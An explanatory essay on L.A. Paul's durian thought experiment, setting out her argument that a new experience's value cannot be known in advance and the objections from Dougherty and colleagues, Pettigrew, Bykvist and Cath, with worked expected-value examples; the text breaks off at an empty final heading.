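# L.A. Paul's durian example: choosing an experience you cannot know in advance

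## What is the durian example, and what problem does it raise?

The durian example is a thought experiment about choosing an experience one has never had. The philosopher L.A. Paul used it in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Durian is a strong-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia. According to Paul, a person who has never eaten it cannot rationally choose between durian and a familiar fruit by comparing how much they would value the two tastes. Philosophers have since debated what the example implies for decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain.

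### The breakfast menu

In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul (2014) asked her audience to imagine choosing between ripe pineapple and ripe durian from a breakfast menu in Thailand. You have eaten ripe pineapple and think it pretty good, but you have never eaten durian. The natural way to decide is to imagine eating each fruit and order the one you would like better. Memory lets you do this for pineapple but not for durian.

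The book has the same menu, as the philosopher Vida Yao notes in *Eros and Anxiety*, and its diner is visiting Thailand for the first time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes two reports about durian from the book: that it smells like dead rats, and that people either love or despise it. The talk includes other descriptions: one person compared eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, another compared it to French kissing a dead rat, and a chef called the taste "indescribable". Paul told the audience that she had never tried the fruit.

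Such reports are not enough for the diner, because people who know durian disagree about it. Paul points out that chefs with trained palates disagree as widely as anyone else. A guest on a Smithsonian magazine podcast, who grew up on durian and loves it, explained that Malaysian hotels and shopping malls ban the fruit because its smell lingers for hours. Paul concludes in her book that experiences vary too much for you to rely on testimony, and that current science cannot tell you how you will respond (quoted in Reuter and Messerli, 2018, *Transformative Decisions*). Her critics ask whether reports could still support a rough estimate.

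Even if everyone who had eaten durian agreed that it was delicious, you would still not know how it tastes. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, asks the reader to describe the sky without colour words, since that is the only description one could offer a person who had never seen colour. Comparisons and metaphors help only a listener who has already had the right experiences. A diner can recall vanilla and a sewer, but only someone who has eaten durian can tell whether the two together resemble it.

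### What experience teaches

The model for this claim is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson devised in the 1980s. Paul (2015) retells it in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, an article mainly about parenthood. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a colourless cell. She has used black-and-white books and television lectures to learn all of physics and the other sciences, including everything about light, the eye and the brain's response to each wavelength. When she leaves the cell and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, which none of her lessons had taught her.

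Mary gains what-it-is-like knowledge, which is knowledge of how an experience feels. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") when it teaches you what it is like and you could not have known this without having it. Mary's first sight of red and a first taste of durian are both examples. Whether an experience qualifies depends on the person, because it must be new to them. The podcast guest who grew up eating durian learns nothing of this sort from eating another one.

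Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. If Mary knew every physical fact and still had something to learn, he argued, then some facts are not physical. Physicalists have answered that Mary only comes to know an old fact in a new way, or that she gains an ability rather than a new fact. Paul lists these possibilities without choosing among them. Her own argument requires only that Mary does not know what seeing red is like before her release, which a physicalist can accept.

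Paul's closest predecessor is David Lewis, in his essay "What Experience Teaches". Lewis had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, and he held that no lessons about it, however thorough, would tell him what it tasted like. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, quotes him as saying that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to find out how it feels. Paul also hedges. She writes that such knowledge comes only through experience "practically speaking", which is a claim about human beings as they are and leaves open whether another source is possible in principle.

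Paul adopts Lewis's view of what the first taste gives you. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (Cath, 2022) explains that a person who has an experience for the first time gains the abilities to imagine it, recognise it, and mentally model future experiences of the same kind. After one durian, you could recognise the taste with your eyes shut, or imagine it a week later when someone offers you durian ice cream. On Paul's account, you also use these powers of imagination to judge how much you would value having the experience again, so having tasted pineapple lets you judge how much you would value eating it tomorrow.

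### The missing number

Decision theorists commonly rank options by expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the formula in M-Phi's *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a post on a blog about mathematical philosophy. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

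V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(A, S)

Here A is an act, such as ordering pineapple, and S is a possible state of the world. p(S) is the chooser's credence in S, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. U(A, S) is the utility, or value, to the chooser of doing A when S holds, and Σ means adding up the results for all the states. By this standard, a rational chooser picks an act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. A win brings a profit of $105 and a loss costs the $100, so the expected value of betting is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100), or $2.50. Not betting is worth $0, so betting is the better choice for someone who maximises expected value.

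For the breakfast choice, suppose you value the taste of ripe pineapple at 6, on a scale where going without fruit counts as 0. If the fruit is certain to be ripe, pineapple has an expected value of 1 × 6 = 6. Durian has an expected value of 1 × ?, which you can't calculate because you don't know how much you would value its taste. Entering 0 for the unknown would mean judging durian to be exactly as good as no fruit, and you have no grounds for that judgement either.

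More information about the kitchen does not help. Suppose the fruit has a 0.8 chance of being ripe, and ripe pineapple is worth 6 to you and unripe pineapple 1. The expected value of pineapple is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. You may know the chance that the durian is ripe just as exactly, but you can only write 0.8 × ? + 0.2 × ? because you don't know what ripe or unripe durian is worth to you.

Paul expresses this by saying that the utility of tasting durian is, in a certain sense, "not defined". The diner cannot know this value when ordering. In her 2015 article, Paul says that the obstacle in her parallel case, the choice to have a child, is epistemic, not metaphysical. There can be a fact about how much a person would value the experience, since the person might guess a value beforehand and later find that the guess was close. A lucky guess does not make the decision rational, because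 Paul holds that a rational chooser needs evidence for the values as well as for the probabilities.

Many decision theorists would object to the word "utility" here. Pettigrew explains on M-Phi that one tradition treats credences and utilities only as a way to represent preferences. If a person's preferences among a rich enough set of acts satisfy certain consistency axioms, a theorem guarantees that some assignment of credences and utilities reproduces their order. On this view, a diner who prefers ordering pineapple, and whose preferences are consistent in this way, already has a utility for durian, whatever they know about its taste. Pettigrew grants that Paul has no counterexample to the axioms. Paul is challenging people who also want the theory to justify preferring an act by how much they value its possible outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are. She says she assumes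 a "realist" reading, on which utilities are real psychological quantities such as strength of desire. The durian problem therefore arises for a diner who wants to justify preferring one dish by how much they value the tastes.

### Unknown probabilities and unknown values

Paul argues that decision theory's usual rules for people who know very little do not cover the durian case, because those rules deal with ignorance of probabilities. Someone who follows the "maximin" rule picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, while someone who follows "maximax" picks the act with the best possible outcome. A person can follow either rule without knowing how likely any outcome is, but must know how good or bad the outcomes are.

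Paul imagines a cautious diner at a restaurant in the American Midwest who orders the plain steak instead of the unusual seafood dish, because chewy, fishy seafood would be the worst result. If the restaurant has enough Michelin stars, the same diner might gamble on the seafood. Either choice can be rational, because the diner has eaten decent steak, good seafood and bad seafood before and can assign a value to each. Paul then moves the diner to Australia, where the choice is between marmalade and Vegemite on toast. A visitor who has never eaten Vegemite or anything like it cannot assign a value to the worst or best case, and so cannot apply either rule.

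In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) counts Paul's cases as examples of "awareness of unawareness", which economists and decision theorists have more recently begun to study. In such cases, people know that an act may have consequences that they cannot yet grasp, and that these could matter a great deal. In textbook decision theory, by contrast, a person may be unsure whether it will rain, but they know what getting wet is and that they would rather stay dry.

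Paul argues that the visitor cannot settle the values by dividing the unknown into two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", because one would also have to know how intense the delicious or disgusting experience would be. Some invented numbers for durian show that the right choice can change while these labels stay the same. Suppose each outcome has a probability of one half and pineapple is still worth 6. If delicious durian is worth 20 and disgusting durian −4, ordering durian has an expected value of 8, and you should order it. If the two values are 9 and −15, the expected value is −3, and you should stay with pineapple.

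That shows only that the labels by themselves are not enough. Paul needs the stronger claim that the diner has no idea how large the numbers are, because she accepts that rough values are good enough for ordinary rational choice. She also knows that some models allow imprecise utilities, and she answers that a person considering a first child cannot narrow the range of values in any reasonable way. This is harder to believe about a plate of fruit, because most adults have eaten many delicious and disgusting things and have some sense of how much a mouthful of either can matter.

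### The argument in two premises

Subjective value is Paul's term for the value, to the person concerned, of what it is like to have an experience. It covers more than pleasure and pain. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book under the book's own title, quotes her as including the beliefs, emotions and desires that are part of a rich experience. With that term in hand, Cath reconstructs the core of her reasoning as two premises and a conclusion, which for durian come out as follows:

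1. You can know what it is like to taste durian only if you have tasted it (the knowledge premise).
2. You can judge the subjective value of tasting durian, even approximately, only if you know what it is like to taste it (the value premise).
3. Therefore you can judge the subjective value of tasting durian, even approximately, only if you have tasted it.

The conclusion follows as long as "know what it is like" means the same in both premises. If you cannot judge the value of one of the two tastes, you cannot choose rationally between them by comparing their values.

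The case of Jackson's Mary supports the knowledge premise more than the value premise, and Paul comes close to conceding this in a footnote. Mary has a complete science of the brain, so she might be able to work out in advance which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. She might then know that she would love red without knowing what it looks like. Paul sets this possibility aside because no actual person has such a science. She adds that even if Mary somehow knew she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle whether Mary could put a rough value on the experience. If she could, part of the diner's trouble with durian comes from the poor evidence people happen to have.

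Bykvist finds two accounts in the book of what determines subjective value. Paul sometimes writes that it depends on what the person cares about. In that case, Bykvist argues, you need to know only that you will like the experience, and how much, which is less than knowing what it is like. Elsewhere she writes that the value of tasting durian depends partly on how intense the taste is, not just on whether you find it good or bad. This would tie value more closely to the felt character of the experience, and so would help the value premise, but it is an odd account of value. In his 2019 paper, Bykvist observes that wine connoisseurs care most about balance and do not give the highest marks to the wine with the most intense acidity, sweetness and tannins. His objection counts against treating intensity itself as a measure of value. Paul can still say that intensity affects how strongly you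 will like or dislike a taste, and that you cannot foresee this.

### What the diner may still do

It can still be rational to order durian. Paul tells her audience that in a low-stakes case you might value discovery, flip a coin, or try durian "for the heck of it", and she objects to none of these. But you cannot order durian on the grounds that you would like its taste better than pineapple's, or turn it down on the grounds that you would enjoy the pineapple more, because neither claim is better supported than the other.

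The argument also doesn't apply to a diner who decides on other grounds, such as an allergy or the price. Reuter and Messerli stress that Paul's challenge arises only where subjective value is central to the decision, and they doubt that it is central to many of the large decisions that interest her, such as whether to become a parent. The breakfast example suits her argument better. Bykvist, who rejects much of what Paul says about large decisions, agrees that someone in a safe place with nothing else at stake can sensibly care only about how the fruit will taste, and that a curious person who tries it for that reason acts rationally. After the first bite, the diner can assign a value to the experience of eating durian, and can compare it with pineapple in the ordinary way at the next breakfast.

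## Can other people's reports tell you how much you would value the taste?

Reports from people who have eaten durian cannot teach you what it tastes like, but they might still give you a rough idea of how much you would value the taste. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) use this possibility to argue against the value premise in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They agree with Paul that you cannot know what durian tastes like before you try it, but they deny that this stops you from estimating how much you would value the taste.

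To separate knowing how an experience feels from knowing its value to a given person, they imagine that Jackson's Mary prefers the taste of sugar to the taste of salt, while her prison guard prefers salt. The same taste is then worth more to one than to the other. You could object that sugar may not taste the same to both, but their other examples do not depend on its tasting the same. Someone who has never spent a year in isolation in a high-security prison does not know what that is like, yet can judge that it would be bad. It is also rational to refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars, even if you have never felt extreme pain.

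### Testimony about value

Dougherty and colleagues describe a case called the Mystery Closet, in which Mary reads a flyer for a funfair where customers step into a closet and have an experience so rare that almost none of them has had it before. Entry is free. Thousands have gone in, and every one has said they greatly valued the experience. Mary does not know what it is like, but Dougherty and colleagues argue that she has excellent evidence that she would value it, and that it would be rational for her to go in.

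Durian eaters disagree about the taste, so the paper adds a case called Durian (Simplified). Mary reads that half of the people who eat durian quite like the taste and the other half find it slightly nauseating. She should then have a credence of 0.5 that she would enjoy it. Dougherty and colleagues think that Mary should not eat the durian if she is risk-averse, but can rationally eat it if she is risk-loving. This makes sense if quite liking the taste is about as good as feeling slightly sick is bad, because her expected enjoyment is then close to zero and the right choice depends on her attitude to risk.

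Paul objected that the labels "delicious" and "disgusting" leave out how intense the experience would be. "Quite like" and "slightly nauseating" give a rough intensity. Someone who has eaten durian could be more exact by telling you that they would choose it over mango but not over a ripe peach. You would then know roughly how that person ranks durian among fruits you know, but you still wouldn't know how it tastes.

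In a note, Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed in personal communication that Mary can be rational to accept the testimony in both cases. This is a large concession, because it means the value premise doesn't hold for every new experience. Paul added that in many real cases people value the same experience very differently. But people also vary in Durian (Simplified), so disagreement alone can't be the obstacle to relying on testimony. The difference is that Mary knows how many eaters are on each side and roughly how strongly they feel, and a real diner usually doesn't.

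In a more realistic version, Durian (Complex), Mary lacks this information. She reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting. A pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and her guards think it is not a big deal either way. Mary cannot tell how large the minority is or how much enjoyment "king of fruits" stands for. Dougherty and colleagues grant that such evidence may be too messy for exact numbers, but they argue that messy evidence causes the same problem even when the experiences involved are familiar. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You know what toothpaste is, but you still cannot say exactly how confident to be that the next object will be another tube.

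They suspect that Paul's argument seems convincing because it conflates two kinds of ignorance. You may not know what a particular experience is like, or you may not know which of several experiences you will have. When it looks like rain, for example, you may not know whether you will walk home wet or dry, but you know what both are like. Decision theory is designed for such cases. Much of the diner's trouble with durian is similar, because the diner does not know whether breakfast will be a pleasure or an ordeal.

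### Watching other people eat

Behaviour is also evidence about value. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog, Sparky, who bounds along a beach, fetches a ball from the sea and chases a seagull with his tail wagging. Anyone can see Sparky is enjoying himself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog on a beach. Similarly, a lifelong teetotaller who watches a drunk person laughing can tell the drunk is having a good time.

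In Thailand, you could watch other diners eat durian. Someone who reaches for a second piece probably likes it, and someone who spits it out does not. You could also notice how much people pay for the fruit, which is easier to interpret than a phrase like "king of fruits". But most people who order durian already know they like it, so their enjoyment shows little about how a newcomer will react. Watching other newcomers try it would be more useful.

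### The threat to other decisions

Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's reasoning, if it worked, would undermine almost every decision. Suppose Mary has left her cell and someone asks her on a date. She should think there is some chance, however small, that accepting will one day lead to parenthood, which she has never experienced. To calculate the expected value of accepting, she needs a value for being a parent. Nearly any option has some chance of leading to a new experience, such as a first flight, a first bereavement or a mid-life crisis. If people can't assign values to new experiences, they can calculate the expected value of hardly any option.

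Even ordering pineapple would be affected. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the kitchen sends durian by mistake and you eat it. The expected value of ordering pineapple is then 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × ?, which you can't calculate either. The natural answer, that the unknown part is too small to matter, assumes limits on the value of durian that you set without tasting it. If those limits are 100 and −100 on this scale, for example, the total must lie between 4.94 and 6.94.

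Paul told the Edge audience that her problem is "fairly far-reaching" but "doesn't destroy decision theory". Her later work also concentrates on high-stakes choices. That does not fully answer the charge, because a low-stakes choice such as accepting a date can lead to a high-stakes outcome. To keep ordinary planning rational, she has to accept that people can put some limits on the value of experiences they have not had, and a piece of fruit is an easy case.

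### A one-off choice

Some invented numbers show how reports could guide the diner. Suppose that this is your only chance to eat durian, so that nothing you learn from it can help you at a later breakfast. Pineapple is worth 6 to you. Durian will be worth 10 if you like it and −4 if you dislike it. If p is your credence that you will like it, then:

V(durian) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 14p − 4

At even odds, durian is worth 3, so pineapple is the better choice. Durian is better only if 14p − 4 is greater than 6, which means p must be greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

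You do not always need an exact credence. If the reports support anything from 0.2 to 0.6, durian is worth between −1.2 and 4.4, and pineapple is the better choice throughout that range. If they support anything from 0.5 to 0.9, durian is worth between 3 and 8.6, and the better choice depends on which credence you use. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, describes two kinds of rule for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of the credences, so you may order either fruit. A conservative rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on all of them, so it permits neither.

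The numbers so far are utilities, which in standard decision theory already reflect your attitude to risk. Valuing pineapple at 6 on this scale means you would be just as happy with a certain plate of pineapple as with a 5/7 chance of durian you like and a 2/7 chance of durian you dislike. If you needed better odds to choose durian, pineapple's utility would be above 6. Lowering durian's expected utility because it is risky would count the risk twice.

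If the numbers measure enjoyment instead, a risk-averse diner can reasonably want a better than 5/7 chance of liking durian. Suppose the diner's utility is √(enjoyment + 4), where adding 4 makes the worst outcome zero. Pineapple then has a utility of √10, or about 3.16. Durian has a utility of √14, or about 3.74, if the diner likes it, and 0 if not. Durian is therefore the better choice only if the diner's credence in liking it is above about 0.85.

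### Every possible utility

Pettigrew calls this way of setting up the problem the fine-graining response. You divide the outcome "I eat durian" into finer possibilities, such as "I eat durian and it is worth 10 to me" and "I eat durian and it is worth −4 to me". Each possibility includes its own value, so the calculation no longer contains an unknown value, and you are left uncertain about which possibility is real.

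In the discussion after Paul's Edge talk, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier asked how her cases differ from any other source of uncertainty. Paul answered that in her cases the values themselves are unknown. She allowed that someone could list every possible utility and be uncertain which one applies, but said that this pushes everything into "massive uncertainty" and that the decision then "becomes horrible in a different sense".

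You can still calculate an expected value from a long list of possible values. If you think every whole number from −10 to 10 is equally likely, durian has an expected value of 0 and you should order pineapple. If the list extends to 30, durian has an expected value of 10 and you should order durian. Paul's reply is strong when you have no reason to end the list at 10 rather than 30, because your choice then depends on an arbitrary limit. If the list has no limits, you can't treat its values as equally likely, since no probability distribution gives the same chance to every whole number.

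It is hard to set limits on how good or bad becoming a parent could be, but easier to do so for tasting a fruit. Unless you are allergic, the experience can only be so bad, because you can stop after one bite and rinse your mouth. Reports from the many people who have eaten the fruit give you some idea of how good it can be. Mercier suggested that a diner could also consider how much they usually like novel foods. Paul agreed that people can use such heuristics in realistic cases, but stressed that this may mean giving up the natural way of deciding.

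### Which eaters are like you?

The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended Paul's conclusion with a different argument, about what you can learn from statistics about other people. As Pettigrew explains, Moss holds that a credence can count as knowledge, and that it gives you a reason to act only if it does. A credence that you copy from a statistic may not count as knowledge. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but you can't conclude that a particular man of 35 has a 0.7% chance of dying, because the rate may be quite different among men or among people of 35, groups that Moss calls alternative reference classes.

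Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of all durian eaters like it. If you adopt 0.8 as your credence that you will like it, durian is worth 7.2 in the one-off choice and you should order it. But most of those people may have grown up with durian, and you are a visitor. If only 40% of visitors like it, durian is worth 1.6 to you and you should order pineapple.

Pettigrew answers that your credence should include this doubt. If you think it equally likely that 80% or 40% of visitors like durian, your credence that you will like it should be 0.6. Durian is then worth 4.4, so pineapple is the better choice. Pettigrew agrees with Moss that using 80% as your credence would be a mistake if you knew that visitors might differ. But people rarely know all the causes of anything complicated, and if they had to rule out every alternative before acting, they could hardly act on a forecast of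 rain.

According to Pettigrew, both Moss and Paul think it acceptable to use statistics about other people when choosing between Vegemite and Marmite, a similar British spread. On Moss's view, alternative reference classes are not relevant when the stakes are low. They are still worth considering because they can change which fruit is the better choice, but they do not prevent someone from rationally ordering one.

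### Choosing by what it would be like for you

Paul also replies that if you use other people's values, you give up the kind of choice you set out to make. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she accepts that expert advice fills the gap in one sense, because it gives you information about values that you can't get for yourself, but she says it doesn't help you understand what the option is like. She could tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, and he would still not know what seeing green is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, she holds that people who rely on such information are not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like.

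Paul connects this with authenticity, which for her requires you to make the choice from your own point of view. Villiger (2024) notes in the survey *Transformative Experience* that, for Paul, relying on testimony can sometimes lead to a rational choice, but usually makes the choice less authentic than she finds acceptable. She makes an exception where science can predict the value of an experience very accurately, as with the long-term harm of heroin. The Mystery Closet might be a similar exception, but durian is not, because people disagree about it so much.

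Dougherty and colleagues answer that a choice can be first-personal in two ways. You can imagine yourself having the experience, or you can aim to satisfy your own preferences. Relying on reports means giving up the imagining, but a customer who enters the Mystery Closet is still trying to get something they will like. Pettigrew contrasts this with settling a moral question by following society's norms. A person who does that replaces their own values with other people's, whereas if you consult durian eaters, you are collecting evidence about your own tastes.

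Paul's reply matters little when the choice is about a fruit. You cannot order durian because you have imagined the taste and want it, but people often order a dish because a friend with similar tastes recommends it, and nobody thinks they have betrayed themselves. Pettigrew reports that Paul herself sees a threat to authenticity only in significant life decisions. The reply also does not defend the value premise, which is about whether you can judge the value of durian even roughly, not whether you have judged it in the right way.

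### Is it enough to know that you will like it?

Whether reports can supply the right value depends on which of Bykvist's two readings of subjective value is correct. Bykvist argues that if your response to the taste sets its value, you can work with credences about whether, and how much, you will like it. At Edge, the psychologist Fiery Cushman similarly suggested that people already know what utility is, so others can tell them how much of it an experience has. Paul replied that utility should not mean simple pleasure and pain, and that experience has a value of its own.

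Her reply is closer to the other reading, on which features such as intensity add value in their own right. A report that someone liked durian could then leave out part of what matters. But Bykvist argues that reports would still help. When you buy wine without tasting it, you can take advice from experts you trust who know what you tend to enjoy. If they disagree, you can give more weight to those you trust more. A visitor to Thailand could do the same with people who know durian.

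Other people's reports would not satisfy someone whom Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson call a "texture fetishist" in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). For such a person, the value of an outcome depends very largely on the exact texture of experiencing it. Bykvist imagines a crystal ball that shows a texture fetishist how happy and wealthy they would be as a parent, how their career would go and how happy the child would be. That person still can't assess parenthood, because they don't know exactly how it would feel. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that rationality does not require anyone to become one.

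If the crystal ball showed most people that they would enjoy the durian more than the pineapple and be glad they ordered it, they would order it without asking for more detail. The objection is a little weaker for food than for parenthood, because flavour is what a diner cares about. But a diner can want a flavour they will enjoy without needing to know in advance what it will be. The value premise fits best someone who seeks out unusual tastes to find out what each is like, because a forecast of enjoyment would leave out much of what that person values.

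### When risk is part of the value

Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, raises a different objection to the standard way of measuring utility, devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In this method, you assign values to a best and a worst outcome, then find the gamble between them that you consider as good as a third outcome for certain. The 5/7 chance that matched a guaranteed plate of pineapple is an example. The method assumes that a chance is valuable only because of the outcome it might bring.

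Randell argues that the method fails when risk is part of what makes an experience worth having. Mountaineers value a climb partly because they face real danger and might not reach the top. A climb with a guaranteed summit would be a different experience, so its value would not be the value of the climb they care about.

This does not normally affect durian. Randell mentions the fruit only as an example of an experience that teaches you what it is like. His main cases are mountaineering and becoming a teacher, and he accepts that the standard method is adequate for "more mundane outcomes". If you like durian, you will probably like it about as much whether you expected to or not. The exception is a diner who orders it for the thrill of not knowing. If the thrill adds 2 to both outcomes, durian is worth 12 or −2, and it beats pineapple at any credence above 4/7 instead of 5/7. Randell objects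 to repairs of this kind because the thrill depends on a real chance of disliking the fruit, while the method values each outcome as if it were certain. The standard calculation may therefore be slightly wrong for this diner, by about the value of a small thrill.

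## Can foods you already know tell you what durian is like?

Foods you already know could tell you something about durian if knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. Paul treats this knowledge as all or nothing in her knowledge premise, but the philosopher Yuri Cath thinks there are grades in between. He argues that once you distinguish them, her argument works for far fewer experiences than she intends.

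### Gold, silver and bronze

*Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) begins with a puzzle. Many people would say that you cannot know what war is like unless you have been in one, yet plenty of people read books to find out. Karl Marlantes wrote one, *What It Is Like to Go to War*, partly for readers who had never fought. People also talk as if this knowledge could be partial. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never gone to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. It sounds natural to say that she knows what war is like better than most civilians do, though not as well as Marlantes.

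To explain this, Cath compares knowing what something is like with knowing where something is. If you know where the best coffee is, there is some place of which you know that the best coffee is there. Similarly, if you know what eating durian is like, there is some way of feeling of which you know that eating durian feels that way. You can know this on better or worse grounds, and Cath sorts the grounds into three grades. Applied to durian, they are:

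- Gold: you have eaten durian, and your idea of the taste comes from attending to your own experience of it.
- Silver: you have never eaten durian, but you have had experiences that resemble it, and you know about the resemblance. Suppose a friend tells you that the flesh is like custard and smells of onions. You remember both and think, "Durian is partly like this."
- Bronze: you have only descriptions, and no similar experience to connect them with.

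Someone with bronze knowledge may know many truths. Cath imagines Mary, still in her colourless room, pointing at a brain scan of someone looking at red. She comes to know that *that* is how seeing red feels. Most people would still deny that she knows what seeing red is like, because her understanding of "that" doesn't draw on any experience of her own.

Silver knowledge varies in quality because one experience can resemble another closely or only slightly. A diner who has eaten custard and strong cheese may be nearer to knowing how durian tastes than one who has eaten only apples. Kind uses the term "scaffolding" for the mental work of starting from experiences you have had, then adding to, subtracting from and modifying them. Descriptions help you choose which experiences to start from.

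### Two meanings of "know"

Cath objects that Paul's two premises seem true together only because "know what it is like" means something different in each. You can check this by using the same grade of knowledge in both.

If knowing the taste of durian means having gold knowledge of it, the knowledge premise is true by definition, because you can have gold knowledge of the taste only if you have eaten durian. The value premise then becomes the claim that you can judge the value of the taste, even approximately, only if you have gold knowledge of it. This claim is much bolder than it first seemed and needs an argument, since someone who knows custard, onions and a good description of durian might be able to put a rough value on the taste.

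The value premise is easier to accept if it refers to silver knowledge, since you plausibly need experience of something similar before you can judge a taste. But the knowledge premise is then false, because silver knowledge is by definition knowledge that people have without having had the experience. Bronze knowledge has the same effect. If you use gold in the knowledge premise and silver in the value premise, both may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a diner who has never eaten durian lacks gold knowledge but might still have the silver knowledge needed to judge the value.

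Cath calls the silver version of the knowledge premise trivially false, which is a little hasty for a particular food. If nothing resembles durian, nobody can have silver knowledge of it, and the objection has to rely on bronze knowledge alone. Reports about how much people like the fruit may then be enough to give it a rough value, as Dougherty and colleagues argue, but familiar foods would not help.

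### Imperfect models

Cath supports the objection mainly with an argument about memory, which he calls the modelling argument. On Paul's account, the diner judges the value of another plate of pineapple by imagining it. This has to mean simulating the taste, not just remembering facts about pineapple, such as that it is sweet, because a friend could tell the diner facts of that sort about durian.

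Imagining pineapple, however, gives you much less than eating it does. Cath points out that picturing a familiar face gives you less information than seeing it, and feels different. People also vary in how well they can picture things, and those with aphantasia have weak mental images or none. If only a perfect simulation could reveal the value of an experience, you could judge the value of eating pineapple only while you were eating it. Paul rejects that conclusion, so she has to accept that an imperfect simulation can give you a rough estimate of the value.

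Cath then adds what he calls a parity premise. If you can judge roughly what pineapple is worth to you using an imperfect model built from memories of it, then you could, in principle, do the same for durian using an imperfect model built from similar foods. Paul cannot reject the durian model simply because it is incomplete, since the pineapple model is incomplete too.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the qualification "in principle" matters. A memory of pineapple is usually a faint version of the right taste, whereas a model of durian made from custard and onions could be vivid and still be wrong about the part that matters most. You could not check it before the first bite. You can also remember whether you liked pineapple even if you can't recall its taste, but you have no such memory of durian to correct a bad model.

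In 2022 Mathony and Messerli drew on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, of how well people forecast their own feelings. As Cath reports it, the research supports the claim that people are inaccurate at predicting how happy an experience will make them, but no worse when the experience is transformative. This fits the parity premise, but it does not help the diner much, because both kinds of forecast may be too inaccurate to act on. Cath also points out that Paul could deny that predicting happiness is a good measure of how well someone can model an experience. You might correctly predict that breakfast will leave you in a good mood without having any idea of the flavour. A finding about happiness in general is therefore weak evidence on whether strong cheese is a good guide to durian.

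### Does durian resemble anything?

Cath accepts that his objection fails for radically new sensory experiences. He takes an example from Paul's book, in which a blind saxophonist has one chance at surgery that would let him see. Nothing the saxophonist has heard or touched is similar enough to sight to help him imagine a sunset. He would plausibly need some experience of seeing before he could put even a rough value on the view. Mary is in a similar position in her room, because shades of grey are a poor basis for imagining red.

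Cath does not say whether durian belongs with these cases. The diner is clearly better off than the saxophonist, because a person who can taste and smell has already tasted thousands of flavours. Anyone who has eaten custard can probably imagine durian's sweetness and soft texture, but it is less certain that they can imagine its smell. Kind raises the possibility that some simple experiences are "undifferentiated wholes", with no parts that you could imagine separately. If the smell of durian is like this, you cannot imagine it by combining other smells. But she also thinks it is unclear whether any experience is this simple, since an apparent example may turn out to have parts when you examine it. People who know durian often compare it with sewers and dead rats, which suggests that they notice resemblances to other smells.

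You may have to look for those resemblances in unlikely places. Someone who enjoys green and red grapes can expect to enjoy a yellow one, because grapes of different colours tend to taste alike. But other fruit may be a poor guide to durian. In the discussion after her Edge talk, Paul said that you might eat all the other fruit you want and still be no closer to knowing what durian tastes like, but that someone who had done a lot of sewage work and inhaled the fumes might have "some insight" into the experience. She thought discovering such connections would be a way to get "at least a partial value", though it would not remove all of the problems.

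A sewage worker who learned of the connection would have what Cath calls silver knowledge. If a "partial value" is a rough estimate of how much the worker would value the taste, Paul's remark contradicts the value premise, which rules out even approximate judgements. But she may mean only that the worker could assign a value to one part of the experience without knowing the value of the whole.

That weaker reading leads to a better defence of Paul, which Cath calls the keystone reply. Durian might share most of its qualities with foods you know and still have one distinctive quality that largely determines whether you love it or hate it. Correctly imagining its custard-like qualities would then do little to help you predict your reaction. Cath discusses this reply in connection with parenthood, and answers that a distinctive quality can itself resemble other things. Durian's distinctive quality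 may be new to you and still be close to something in a ripe cheese.

His answer is less convincing for durian than for experiences that last for years. A mistake about one of the many parts of a parent's life may not matter much overall, but a mouthful of fruit has so few parts that one bad smell can ruin it. What you know about yourself can still help. Cath points out that someone who panics in small spaces can form a fair idea of what caving would be like for her, even if she has never been in a cave. Similarly, someone who has never managed to swallow blue cheese has some reason to expect trouble with durian.

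In *Familiar transformative experiences*, Randell argues that if people can imagine transformative experiences, it becomes unclear how those experiences could be epistemically transformative at all, and that critics who think people can imagine them have neglected this problem. If you can imagine durian in advance, for example, the first bite might seem to teach you nothing. Cath's grades suggest an answer, because a diner with silver knowledge still lacks gold knowledge until the first bite. The bite would then teach the diner something new about the taste, even if the diner's rough estimate of its value turned out to be right.

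### Mixtures of familiar foods

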